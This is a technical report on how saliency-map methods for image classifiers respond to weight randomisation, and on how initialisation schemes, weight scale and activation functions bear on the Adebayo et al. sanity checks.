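# How weight initialisation and activation functions affect saliency maps

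## What is a saliency map, and what does randomising the network test?

A neural network for image classification takes the pixels of a picture and computes a score for each class it has learned to distinguish. It does this using weights, often millions of numbers adjusted during training, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why the network scored one class above another. A saliency map, also called an attribution, is one way to investigate the reason. It gives each input feature (here, each pixel) a score meant to show how much that feature mattered to one output of the network. The scores form a heatmap when laid over the picture in colour.

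A doctor, for instance, might want to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis, a use that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes. Nobody has a correct map to check the results against. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an input with d features has d unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps fit. Researchers have proposed many methods and have had to find indirect ways to rule out bad ones.

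### Scores on a model with two features

A simple linear model can show what the scores mean. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses one that predicts an investor's capital after ten years from two investments, x₁ and x₂: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000.

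One map is the pair of slopes, (1.05, 10). The second investment matters more on this map, because an extra dollar there brings in almost ten times as much. Another map multiplies each slope by the amount invested, which gives (105,000, 10,000). (The paper mistakenly prints 1,000 for the second product.) The first investment matters more on this map, and the two scores add up to the final capital. Both maps are correct about the model, but they use different meanings of "mattered", and the methods for neural networks differ in the same way.

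### The methods

The slopes correspond to the **gradient** map, the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified it by approximating the network near a given image with a linear model, whose coefficients are the gradient. They dropped the signs and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the colour channels. They differentiated the logit, the network's score for a class before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. A class's probability can also rise because other classes' scores fall.

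**Gradient × input** multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, as in the second map of the investments, and usually keeps the sign.

Both methods look at the slope at a single point, and a network can be flat there. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, although x is the only thing that could have changed the output. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, starts from a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the input:

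(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output. Integrated gradients scores always sum to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. On a linear model with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient × input.

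**Guided backpropagation** alters the backward pass that computes a gradient. Springenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), where they call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient, not a true one. The formulas in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) show the difference. At a ReLU, the ordinary gradient lets the backward signal through if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal itself to be positive. If a signal of −3 reaches an active unit, the ordinary gradient passes it on as −3 and guided backpropagation changes it to 0.

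**Grad-CAM** works at the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse feature images called channels. It averages the gradient of the class score over each channel, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a blurry map of regions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation to recover pixel-level detail.

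**LRP** (layer-wise relevance propagation) divides the output score among the units of the layer below in proportion to each unit's contribution to the weighted sum. It repeats this layer by layer until the whole score has reached the pixels. **DeepLIFT** also works backward, but it distributes the differences between the values of the output and intermediate units and their values on a baseline input. In networks that use only ReLU activations, both methods can give the same result as gradient × input.

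### Replacing the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. The experimenter computes a saliency map for a trained network, replaces the weights with random numbers, computes the map for the same image again, and compares the two. What a network has learned is stored in its weights and other trained parameters, so a map is useful for debugging the network only if it depends on them.

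For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so randomising the weights changes the map, as expected. Gradient × input gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), which also changes, but if x₂ is zero, its score stays zero whatever the weights are.

The test comes in two forms. In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network step by step from the output to the input, keeping each earlier replacement in place. For Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, this took 17 steps, one for each block of layers. Each step overwrote the block's weights, biases and normalisation variables, so no learned values remained after the last step. In independent randomisation, they overwrote a single layer and left all others as trained, to test how much the map depends on that layer.

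A saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomised is a bad sign. The paper's starkest example is a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided backpropagation produced virtually the same map for the trained network as for one with completely random weights, so the map cannot show what the network learned about bones. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that produces plausible outlines without any trained model. They acknowledge that these maps might carry some information about the network's architecture, since even an untrained convolutional network processes images in a non-trivial way.

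A map that changes after randomisation proves much less, because a method that produced new random noise every time would also pass. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. The test is still used on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the cascading form to the maps of an image transformer.

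### Measuring the change

Whether two maps are "the same" depends on the measure, and Adebayo and colleagues used four.

Two of the similarity measures are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which orders the pixels of each map by score and correlates the two orders. A value of 1 means an identical order, 0 no relation and −1 a complete reversal. The first version keeps the signs of the scores. The second takes absolute values first, so that a pixel that counts strongly against a class ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. If randomisation left the size of every score unchanged but flipped half of the signs at random, the correlation of absolute values would be 1 and the signed correlation would be close to 0. Something similar happened with gradient × input and integrated gradients on Inception v3. The signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were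 randomised, while the absolute version still showed a similarity and the bird in the picture was still visible in the maps.

The other two measures come from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window, here with windows of five pixels, and rewards matching local patterns. The histogram of gradients (HOG) summarises which way the brightness changes in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels, and the Pearson correlation of two such summaries then measures how well they agree. (The "gradients" in that name are changes of brightness across the picture and have nothing to do with the derivatives of the network.)

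A baseline test compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with pure Gaussian noise to see how unrelated maps score on the similarity measures. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero. Two masks of uniform noise scored slightly higher on HOG, at 0.078, but this is still very low, so high scores are not automatic. However, the rank correlations can't detect a change in the overall size of the scores, because multiplying every score in a map by a thousand leaves the order of the pixels unchanged.

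### Where the random weights come from

Randomising a network requires choosing an initialisation scheme, which sets the distribution and scale of the random weights. Several schemes are in common use because networks also need random weights at the start of training. The documentation for *torch.nn.init* (2019), part of the popular software library PyTorch, defines the main ones.

A uniform scheme draws every value between two bounds with equal probability. A truncated normal scheme draws from a bell curve and redraws anything that falls outside set limits. The name of the scheme is not enough to describe the weights, because they also depend on those bounds or limits. PyTorch's uniform function draws between 0 and 1 by default, which makes every weight positive. Its truncated normal function cuts off values below −2 and above 2 by default. With a standard deviation of 0.01, those limits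 are 200 standard deviations from the mean, so in practice they cut off nothing.

Other schemes adapt the scale of the initial weights to the size of the layer. Glorot and Bengio (2010) introduced the Glorot scheme in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, while studying why deep networks trained so poorly from random starting weights. When the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, their standard deviation before any correction for the activation function is √(2/(n_in + n_out)), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of connections into and out of a unit.

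The derivation of the Glorot scheme assumes linear units. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, redid it for ReLU. A unit adds up n products of a weight and an incoming activation. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of the sum is n times the variance of one weight times the mean square of the activations. Those activations have just come through a ReLU, which wipes out the negative half of a symmetric distribution, so their mean square is half the variance of the previous layer's sums. From one layer to the next, then, the variance changes by the factor ½ · n · Var(w). If that factor is above 1 the signal explodes in a deep network, and if it is below 1 the signal dies away. He and colleagues set it to exactly 1, which gives

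standard deviation = √(2/n),

with all biases at zero. In a convolutional layer n is the number of pixels in the filter times the number of input channels. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels over 64 channels has n = 576 and a standard deviation of 0.059; over 512 channels the figure drops to 0.021.

Orthogonal initialisation chooses the weights together, rather than independently, so that the rows or columns of the weight matrix are perpendicular and equal in length. With the default scale, such a square matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length.

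An initialisation scheme specifies the distribution from which weights are drawn, while a seed fixes one particular draw so that another person can reproduce it. PyTorch's initialisation functions take the bounds or standard deviation as arguments separate from the random-number generator, which carries the seed. If an experimenter repeats a randomisation test with ten seeds and gets the same result, a lucky draw is an unlikely explanation. However, all ten networks still come from one distribution, so the repetition doesn't show what would happen under another scheme.

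### Activation functions

After a unit computes its weighted sum z, it applies an activation function f. Without activation functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear model. Six activation functions are relevant to this report.

| Function | f(z) | f(0) | Piecewise linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | yes |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 0 | no |
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | 0.5 | no |
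| softplus | ln(1 + eᶻ) | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | no |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | 0 | no |
| SiLU | z · sigmoid(z) | 0 | no |

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU and SiLU look like ReLU with a rounded corner, except that they dip below zero for negative inputs. At z = −1, GELU gives about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27.

ReLU is the only one of the six functions made of straight segments. It is also the only one that is positively homogeneous, which means that scaling z by any positive number scales the output by the same number. Sigmoid and softplus are the only two with a nonzero output at z = 0, and Ancona and colleagues found that this difference matters for LRP.

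The choice of initialisation scheme also depends on the activation function. PyTorch recommends scaling the weights by a correction factor set by the function that follows them: √2 for ReLU, 5/3 for tanh and 1 for sigmoid. It lists no factor for softplus, GELU or SiLU.

### Two questions from a referee

NIPS (now NeurIPS), the conference that accepted *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), has published the referees' reports on the paper. The first referee liked the principle of the randomisation test, but noted that it can expose bad explanations and cannot identify really good ones. The referee also said the draft lacked some "highly relevant experiments", two of which concern choices the authors had made before any test began.

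One of the referee's questions was how much the result depends on the method used to re-initialise the weights. The referee also asked which method the authors had used and, if it differed from the initialisation used for training, what justified it. The published appendix names a truncated normal distribution and reports in one sentence that a uniform distribution gave identical results.

The referee's other question was how the maps change when the activation function is not piecewise linear, and how LRP and DeepLIFT perform in that case. The referee asked because the draft had equated these methods with gradient × input, and objected that the equivalence holds only for piecewise linear activations. The published paper does test LRP and DeepLIFT with cascading randomisation on MNIST's handwritten digits, but ReLU is the only activation function in the networks it describes for those digits.

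## Were the original results checked with more than one weight distribution?

Adebayo and colleagues used a truncated normal distribution and ran a repeat with a uniform one, but they reported scores only for the truncated normal. How much we can conclude from the repeat depends on which results it covered and how different the two distributions were.

### The networks and the main results

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of network. For ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues used a publicly available copy of Inception v3 whose top five predictions include the right class for 93.9% of test images. They trained two simpler networks themselves for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). One was a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and an output layer of 10. The other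 was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with only fully connected layers, of 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units. They report test accuracies of 99.2% for the CNN and 98.7% for the MLP. In these small networks they randomised single layers instead of blocks.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed under cascading randomisation, and the paper counts both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change on any architecture or dataset, however much of the network was random.

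As with Inception v3, gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results, with a signed rank correlation near zero and a higher absolute one. Their signed curves coincided with the plain gradient's, but their maps still resembled the originals by SSIM, HOG and absolute correlation. Both methods would pass the test on signed correlation alone, though someone looking at the maps would probably fail them.

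Grad-CAM's passing result also depends on the measure. On SSIM, its curve was at the top of the plot with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are blurry, so SSIM's five-pixel windows probably contain little local detail that could differ.

Independent randomisation gave similar results. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same whichever single layer was randomised, and the object's outline remained visible with gradient × input and integrated gradients.

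### A correction to guided backpropagation

The guided backpropagation results need a caveat because the first referee of the draft by Adebayo and colleagues questioned whether the method was implemented correctly. The referee noticed that the draft wrongly described the method as setting activations, rather than gradients, to zero. The referee also thought the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked wrong because they matched the guided backpropagation maps pixel for pixel. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it should be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, but it wasn't zero in one such corner of the bird picture.

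After publication, the authors found a bug in their guided backpropagation experiments and posted a revised paper. They noted that the results and conclusions remain the same. Adebayo and colleagues also cite some support that doesn't depend on their code. In a theoretical analysis, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found that guided backpropagation is, under certain conditions, insensitive to replacing the weights with random Gaussian ones.

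### How different were the two distributions?

Adebayo and colleagues mention the uniform distribution twice in their appendix. In the general description of the tests, which covers all the models, they report "identical results". In the paragraph on the CNN, they write only that the results "still hold". The second wording is probably more accurate, since two sets of random draws will not give exactly the same scores. Most likely, the same methods passed with both distributions.

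For the CNN, the truncated normal distribution had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The appendix gives no bounds for the uniform distribution, and these matter a great deal:

- Between −0.0173 and 0.0173, a uniform distribution has a standard deviation of 0.01. It then matches the CNN's normal distribution in mean and (before truncation) in scale, and only the shape is different.
- Between −1 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.58, which is 58 times as large.
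- Between 0 and 1, no weight is negative.

If the bounds were of the first kind, we would expect identical results. The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output, with each path contributing a product of weights. Sums of many roughly independent terms tend towards a bell curve whatever the distribution of each term, so choosing a uniform rather than a normal distribution makes little difference to the map. The repeat would then be a sound check that the exact shape of the distribution doesn't matter, but it would test little else.

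It would leave out scale, among other things. The He scheme sets the standard deviation of a layer's weights to √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to each unit. In this CNN, n is 25 for the first convolutional layer (5 × 5 pixels, one channel), 800 for the second (5 × 5 pixels, 32 channels) and 1,024 for the output layer. The He standard deviations would therefore be 0.283, 0.05 and 0.044, and the weights in the experiment were about 28, 5 and 4 times smaller. Scale can cancel out of some comparisons between maps, but the paper reports no run with He or Glorot weights that would show whether it did here.

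The runs with these two distributions also don't test the effect of dependence between weights, because each weight was drawn independently, and the paper reports no run with orthogonal initialisation. It gives no reason for preferring the truncated normal, although the first referee asked for one.

### Random vectors in place of the gradient

Adebayo and colleagues used the uniform distribution once more, in an experiment without a network. To find out why gradient × input maps still look like the input image, they took an ImageNet image x and drew two random vectors, u and v, to stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. They then multiplied x by each vector and compared the results. They did this with both truncated normal and uniform vectors. The input dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods which approximate gradient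 × input could mostly be returning the input when the gradients look like noise.

For example, suppose three pixels have values 0, 1 and 10, and the random vectors are u = (0.5, −1.2, 0.8) and v = (−0.3, 0.7, −1.1). Multiplying each vector by the pixel values gives (0, −1.2, 8) and (0, 0.7, −11). The absolute values rank the pixels in the same order in both products, so the absolute rank correlation is 1. The signed values rank them in opposite orders, with the third pixel highest in the first product and lowest in the second, so the signed correlation is −1. Over many pixels, the agreements and disagreements in sign average out, and the signed correlation is close to zero. The two measures differed in the same way on Inception v3.

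A rough calculation also shows how much the choice of distribution matters here. The size of a product is |x| times |u|, so its logarithm is ln|x| + ln|u|. If the random vectors are independent of the image, the correlation between the log sizes of the two products, over all pixels that are not zero, is

V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of ln|x| over the image and N is the variance of ln|u|. For a uniform distribution centred on zero, N is exactly 1. For a normal distribution it is about 1.2, with or without truncation at two standard deviations. An image with V = 1 then gives a correlation of 0.50 with uniform vectors and 0.45 with normal ones. With V = 4, the figures are 0.80 and 0.77. The two distributions are close but not identical, and the image makes much more difference than the choice between them. Multiplying u by a constant adds the same amount to every ln|u|, which leaves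 N unchanged.

The signed result is more fragile because it depends on random numbers of both signs, which is another reason the missing bounds matter. If u and v came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, they could not flip any signs. For an image without negative pixel values, the signed correlation would equal the absolute one and would not fall to zero.

The third referee of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues doubted that the experiment generalised. The draft had shown the effect on MNIST, where large areas are black and therefore always score zero. The referee saw no reason to treat black as special in natural photographs, and expected that enough noise in the gradient would change the rank correlation on ImageNet. The published version used ImageNet images instead and still found that the input dominated. The formula is partly consistent with the referee's point, though. When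 most pixels in an image have similar values, V is small, and at V = 0.25 the correlation is only 0.20 with uniform vectors.

### Random labels as a second check

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that didn't require choosing a distribution for the replacement weights. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trained the same architecture until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. This network could only memorise its labels, so it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. The replacement weights came from training, which determined their scale and the dependence between them.

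The results mostly agree with those of the weight test. Gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image, changed substantially. Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected. Gradient × input and integrated gradients changed mainly in sign and kept the shape of the digit. Guided backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the map would have looked plausible to someone who didn't know about the labels.

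This agreement is evidence that the main results don't come from one peculiar choice of random weights, and it is better evidence than the uniform repeat. But it covers only the CNN and the MLP on the two small datasets, not Inception v3. The third referee also questioned the test's logic, because the features that help a network memorise an image could be the same ones that help it classify the image. In that case, a good saliency map might rightly stay similar.

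### The activation question stayed open

We cannot answer the first referee's other question from the MNIST runs for LRP and DeepLIFT, because those networks use only ReLU. Adebayo and colleagues plotted the rank correlation, with and without absolute values, for DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, the LRP rule that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In a ReLU network with no biases and a zero baseline, both methods equal gradient × input, so these plots add little to the gradient × input curves.

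The published paper addresses the objection mainly through its wording, which claims only that ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients approximate gradient × input for piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. Testing other functions would have required a network with, for example, tanh or softplus units, and the paper reports none.

### What later studies put in place of the trained weights

Researchers soon began designing new methods to pass the randomisation test. Gupta and Arora (2019) proposed a fix to existing methods for this purpose in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. The details of the test matter more when researchers design methods to pass it, and later studies have not all replaced the weights in the same way.

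*One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) defines a randomised layer as one reset to its initial value. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) sets layers to their "random initialized version", starting from the final fully connected layer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) measures how far randomisation has progressed through the network as a percentage of the weight variables. In their review, Wang and colleagues say the experimenter can either initialise a layer's weights randomly or shuffle the trained ones.

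| Work | Network and data | Order of randomisation | Replacement for the trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | 17 blocks, output to input | truncated normal; repeated with uniform |
| Adebayo and colleagues | CNN, MNIST and Fashion MNIST | layer by layer, output to input | truncated normal (mean 0, standard deviation 0.01); repeated with uniform |
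| Adebayo and colleagues | MLP, MNIST and Fashion MNIST | layer by layer, output to input | truncated normal; repeated with uniform |
| *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* | several object detectors | growing percentage of weight variables, from the last layers | random values, up to a fully random initialisation |
| *One Wave To Explain Them All* | ResNet-18, ImageNet | layer by layer, output to input | the layer's initial value |
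| *Smooth Deep Saliency* | ResNet34, ImageNet | from the final fully connected layer | the layer's randomly initialised version |
| Wang and colleagues (review) | any | layer by layer | random initialisation, or a shuffle of the trained weights |

Some of these replacements differ in more than the shape of the distribution. Read literally, resetting a layer to its initial value restores the weights it had before training. The trained weights may still resemble those weights, so the saliency maps from before and after the reset could agree more than they would if the new weights were drawn independently. Drawing new weights from the same initialisation scheme avoids this problem, but the short descriptions don't make clear which of the two the experimenters did.

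Shuffling a layer's weights keeps every trained value and changes only its position. If a layer has the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0.5, a shuffle might produce 0, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. The mean, the spread and the share of negative weights stay the same. Drawing new weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 also destroys the trained arrangement, but it usually changes the scale as well. If a saliency map stayed the same after the shuffle but changed after the new draw, the change in scale would be an obvious possible explanation.

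No published experiment seems to have tested the same images and saliency methods with several of these replacement weights and reported the scores together. So when two studies report different curves for the same method, the difference could come from the replacement weights, the network or the similarity measure.

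## When does the scale of the random weights change a saliency map?

A standard deviation of 0.01 is several times smaller than the He scheme would set for any layer of the CNN that Adebayo and colleagues tested. Whether the smaller scale changes the saliency map depends on the architecture. In a plain ReLU network with zero biases, it provably leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged. The proof fails for networks with random biases, batch normalisation, parallel branches or tanh units.

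### A plain chain of ReLU layers

Suppose a network has L layers in a row and no biases. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and each layer except the last then applies ReLU:

S(x) = W_L · ReLU(W_{L−1} · … ReLU(W₁ · x))

Multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant c above 0 makes every weighted sum in that layer c times as large. ReLU is positively homogeneous, so the layer's outputs also become c times as large, and the same factor carries through the later layers to the logit. No sum changes sign, so the same units stay active. The logit is therefore c times its old value for every input, and so is its derivative with respect to every pixel. This also holds with max or average pooling, because the maximum or average of scaled numbers scales in the same way. If each layer has its own constant, the logit and its derivatives are multiplied by the product of the constants.

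Because the whole function scales, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scale with it. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM scale too, since a positive factor doesn't change which signals they set to zero. ε-LRP can deviate because its constant ε stays the same while the weighted sums shrink, so ε may no longer be negligible next to them.

The result also holds in a cascade, provided that the re-initialised biases are zero. The trained layers at the bottom keep their biases, but these only affect the activations entering the randomised layers, which don't depend on the scale of the random weights. All the layers above have zero biases. Independent randomisation is different because the layers above a replaced middle layer keep their trained biases, and smaller random weights make these biases more influential.

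A small network shows both cases. It has two inputs and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), and its output is 2h₁ + 10h₂. At x = (1, 2) only the first unit is active, so the gradient is (6, 2). Dividing the first-layer weights by ten changes the gradient to (0.6, 0.2), which ranks the inputs the same way. The result is different if the second unit has a bias of 1. With the original weights, its sum is −3 + 1 = −2, so it stays off and the gradient is still (6, 2). With the smaller weights, its sum is −0.3 + 1 = 0.7, so it switches on and the gradient becomes (1.6, −1.8). The second input's score is now negative and has the larger absolute value.

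### The CNN, layer by layer

Adebayo and colleagues do not report whether their CNN's convolutions preserve the size of the image. If the convolutions do, the two pooling steps reduce the 28 × 28 pixels to 7 × 7, and with 64 channels each unit of the fully connected layer has 3,136 inputs. The table compares weights of standard deviation 0.01 with He weights in a cascade from the output down.

| Layer | Inputs per unit | He standard deviation | Ratio to 0.01 | Total shrinkage of the gradient so far |
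|---|---|---|---|---|
| output | 1,024 | 0.044 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| fully connected | 3,136 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 11 |
| second convolution | 800 | 0.050 | 5.0 | 56 |
| first convolution | 25 | 0.283 | 28.3 | about 1,600 |

With zero biases, the gradient of the fully randomised network is about 1,600 times smaller than it would be with He weights, and the ranking of the pixels is the same. If the convolutions trim the edges of the image instead, the fully connected layer has only 1,024 inputs and the factor rises to about 2,800. If an experimenter used one seed for both schemes, the two rankings would match pixel for pixel. With different seeds the maps would differ, but only as two draws from a single scheme differ. (For a truncated normal, the cut-off points have to scale along with the standard deviation.)

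These figures are calculated, not measured. Kaiming He and colleagues did a similar calculation for an image classifier with ten convolutional layers. They found that a standard deviation of 0.01 makes the gradient about 17,000 times smaller between the tenth layer and the second, and used this to explain why such networks fail to train. A saliency map can still be usable after the same shrinkage, as long as the numbers don't become too small for the computer to represent. If each of 50 layers shrank the gradient tenfold, standard single-precision numbers would round every score to zero.

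Rank correlations ignore the overall scale, but other measures may not. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for SSIM, one of whose factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If B is an exact copy of A but 1,600 times fainter, this factor is only about 0.001 when C₂ is negligible, although the pattern is identical. Dividing each map by its own largest absolute value first removes the problem. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled the maps they displayed to the range from −1 to 1, and did the same before computing HOG.

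### Biases and batch normalisation

Adebayo and colleagues don't specify in their appendix how they re-initialised the CNN's biases. If the biases also had a standard deviation of 0.01, then for a patch of white pixels with the value 1, the weighted sum of the pixels in the first convolution would have a standard deviation of 0.05, five times that of the biases. If we ignore pooling, the standard deviation of the weighted inputs would fall to about 0.01 in the second convolution, the same as that of the biases, and to about 0.006 in the fully connected layer, where the biases would be larger. The biases, which are the same for every image, would then mostly determine which units in that layer are active.

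With He weights, the weighted inputs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 in all three layers, and biases of 0.01 would have little effect. The two schemes could then produce maps with different rankings.

Batch normalisation can have a similar effect. It subtracts a stored mean m from each weighted sum z and divides by a stored standard deviation s, before applying a learned scale and shift. If an experimenter randomises the weights but keeps the trained m and s, multiplying the weights by c turns (z − m)/s into (cz − m)/s. For small c, the image has almost no influence and the fixed term −m/s dominates. If the experimenter recomputes m and s from data passed through the randomised network, both scale with c, so c cancels except for the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero.

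For Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the batch-normalisation variables, which introduces new random shifts and scales. They don't report how they handled the stored variances. Drawing these from a distribution centred on zero would make about half of them negative, and batch normalisation has to take their square roots.

### Softmax, branches and skip connections

The scaling result applies to a logit, not to a class probability. The derivative of the probability p_k is

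∇p_k = p_k · (∇S_k − Σ_j p_j ∇S_j),

where ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to all the pixels and j runs over the classes. Shrinking the weights shrinks all the logits, which pushes the probabilities towards equality and changes how much each class contributes to the sum. With two classes the expression reduces to p₁p₂(∇S₁ − ∇S₂), so the ranking survives. With three or more classes it can change.

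The scale of the weights can also matter in networks with parallel branches. An Inception block sends its input through several branches with different numbers of convolutions and joins the results. If every convolution's weights become five times smaller, the output of a branch with one convolution shrinks 5-fold and that of a branch with three shrinks 125-fold, so the longer branch contributes 25 times less relative to the shorter one. The map may change as well, because the branches cover areas of different sizes. Batch normalisation with recomputed statistics would undo the shrinkage.

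A residual block computes x + F(x), where F is computed by the block's weighted layers and a skip connection carries x past them. If F consists of two convolutions without biases and their weights are multiplied by c, the block computes x + c²F(x). For small c, both the input and the gradient pass through the block almost unchanged, so randomising it with small weights is closer to deleting it than to replacing it with a random computation. If the filters are 3 × 3 pixels over 64 channels, a standard deviation of 0.01 makes the weighted path about 35 times weaker than He weights would, but with 512 channels it is only about 4 times weaker.

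Binder and colleagues measured how much a skip connection preserves, but they did not vary the scale of the random weights. They re-initialised single layers of ResNet-34, a residual network trained on ImageNet, with He weights. For three images, the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after re-initialisation were clearly correlated. The team also used LRP to separate the part of the explanation that came through the skip connection from the part that came through the weighted layers. When they randomised one convolution in the last block, only the part from the weighted layers changed much. That part was weaker, so the whole map looked almost the same. A map that barely changes here may be accurate, because the network's output has barely changed either.

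### Why normal and uniform weights behave alike

Replacing normal weights with uniform ones of the same variance changes the shape of the weight distribution but not its scale, and should matter little in wide layers. If a unit's weights are independent and have mean zero, the variance of its weighted sum depends on the weights only through their variance. With either distribution, the sum is also close to normally distributed as long as it has many terms and no small group of them dominates.

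Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proved a version of this for whole networks. As the layers of a fully connected network grow wider, its random outputs converge to a Gaussian process, so the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly normal in the limit. The proof requires only conditions on the moments of the weight distribution (averages of powers of the weights), which both normal and uniform weights satisfy. Bassetti and De Palma (2026), in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, extended the result to convolutional networks whose weights are independent, with mean zero and enough finite moments. Real networks have finite width, and *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives explicit bounds on how far they can be from the limit.

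The first layer needs more care because the number of pixels each unit receives doesn't grow with the network's width. In Bassetti and De Palma's result, the later layers depend on the weight distributions through their variances, but the distribution of the first layer's sums also matters. The CNN's first convolution has 25 inputs per unit. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 0 for a normal distribution and −1.2 for a uniform one. For a sum of 25 equally weighted uniform variables it is −0.05, which is close to normal. If only three of the pixels are lit, as may happen at a digit's edge, it is −0.4.

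These theorems are about a network's outputs, but a saliency map usually depends on its gradient. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) helps connect the two by treating the gradient as a sum over the paths on which every ReLU is active. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the products of the weights along two different paths are uncorrelated, and the variance of each product depends only on the variances of the weights. In this model, normal and uniform weights of equal variance therefore give gradients with the same variances and covariances. The model treats the set of active paths as fixed, although in a real network it depends on the same weights.

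The argument also requires that extreme weights be rare. *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (2024) proves that ReLU networks need not approach a Gaussian limit when their weights come from a heavy-tailed distribution with infinite variance. None of the common initialisation schemes uses such a distribution. Trained weights can still be far from normally distributed, as *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out for networks pretrained on another task. If an experimenter shuffles such weights, the equal-variance argument should still roughly apply, as long as their mean is near zero and a few weights don't dominate the rest.

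### Weights that are correlated or not centred on zero

Two initialisation schemes can give each weight the same variance and still produce very different networks. Suppose a unit has 1,024 inputs, all equal to 1. If the weights are independent, each with variance σ², the variance of their sum is 1,024σ². If every pair of weights has a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about 11 times as large, because the small covariances of over half a million pairs add up. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) analyses how signals travel through ReLU networks whose weights are correlated in this way.

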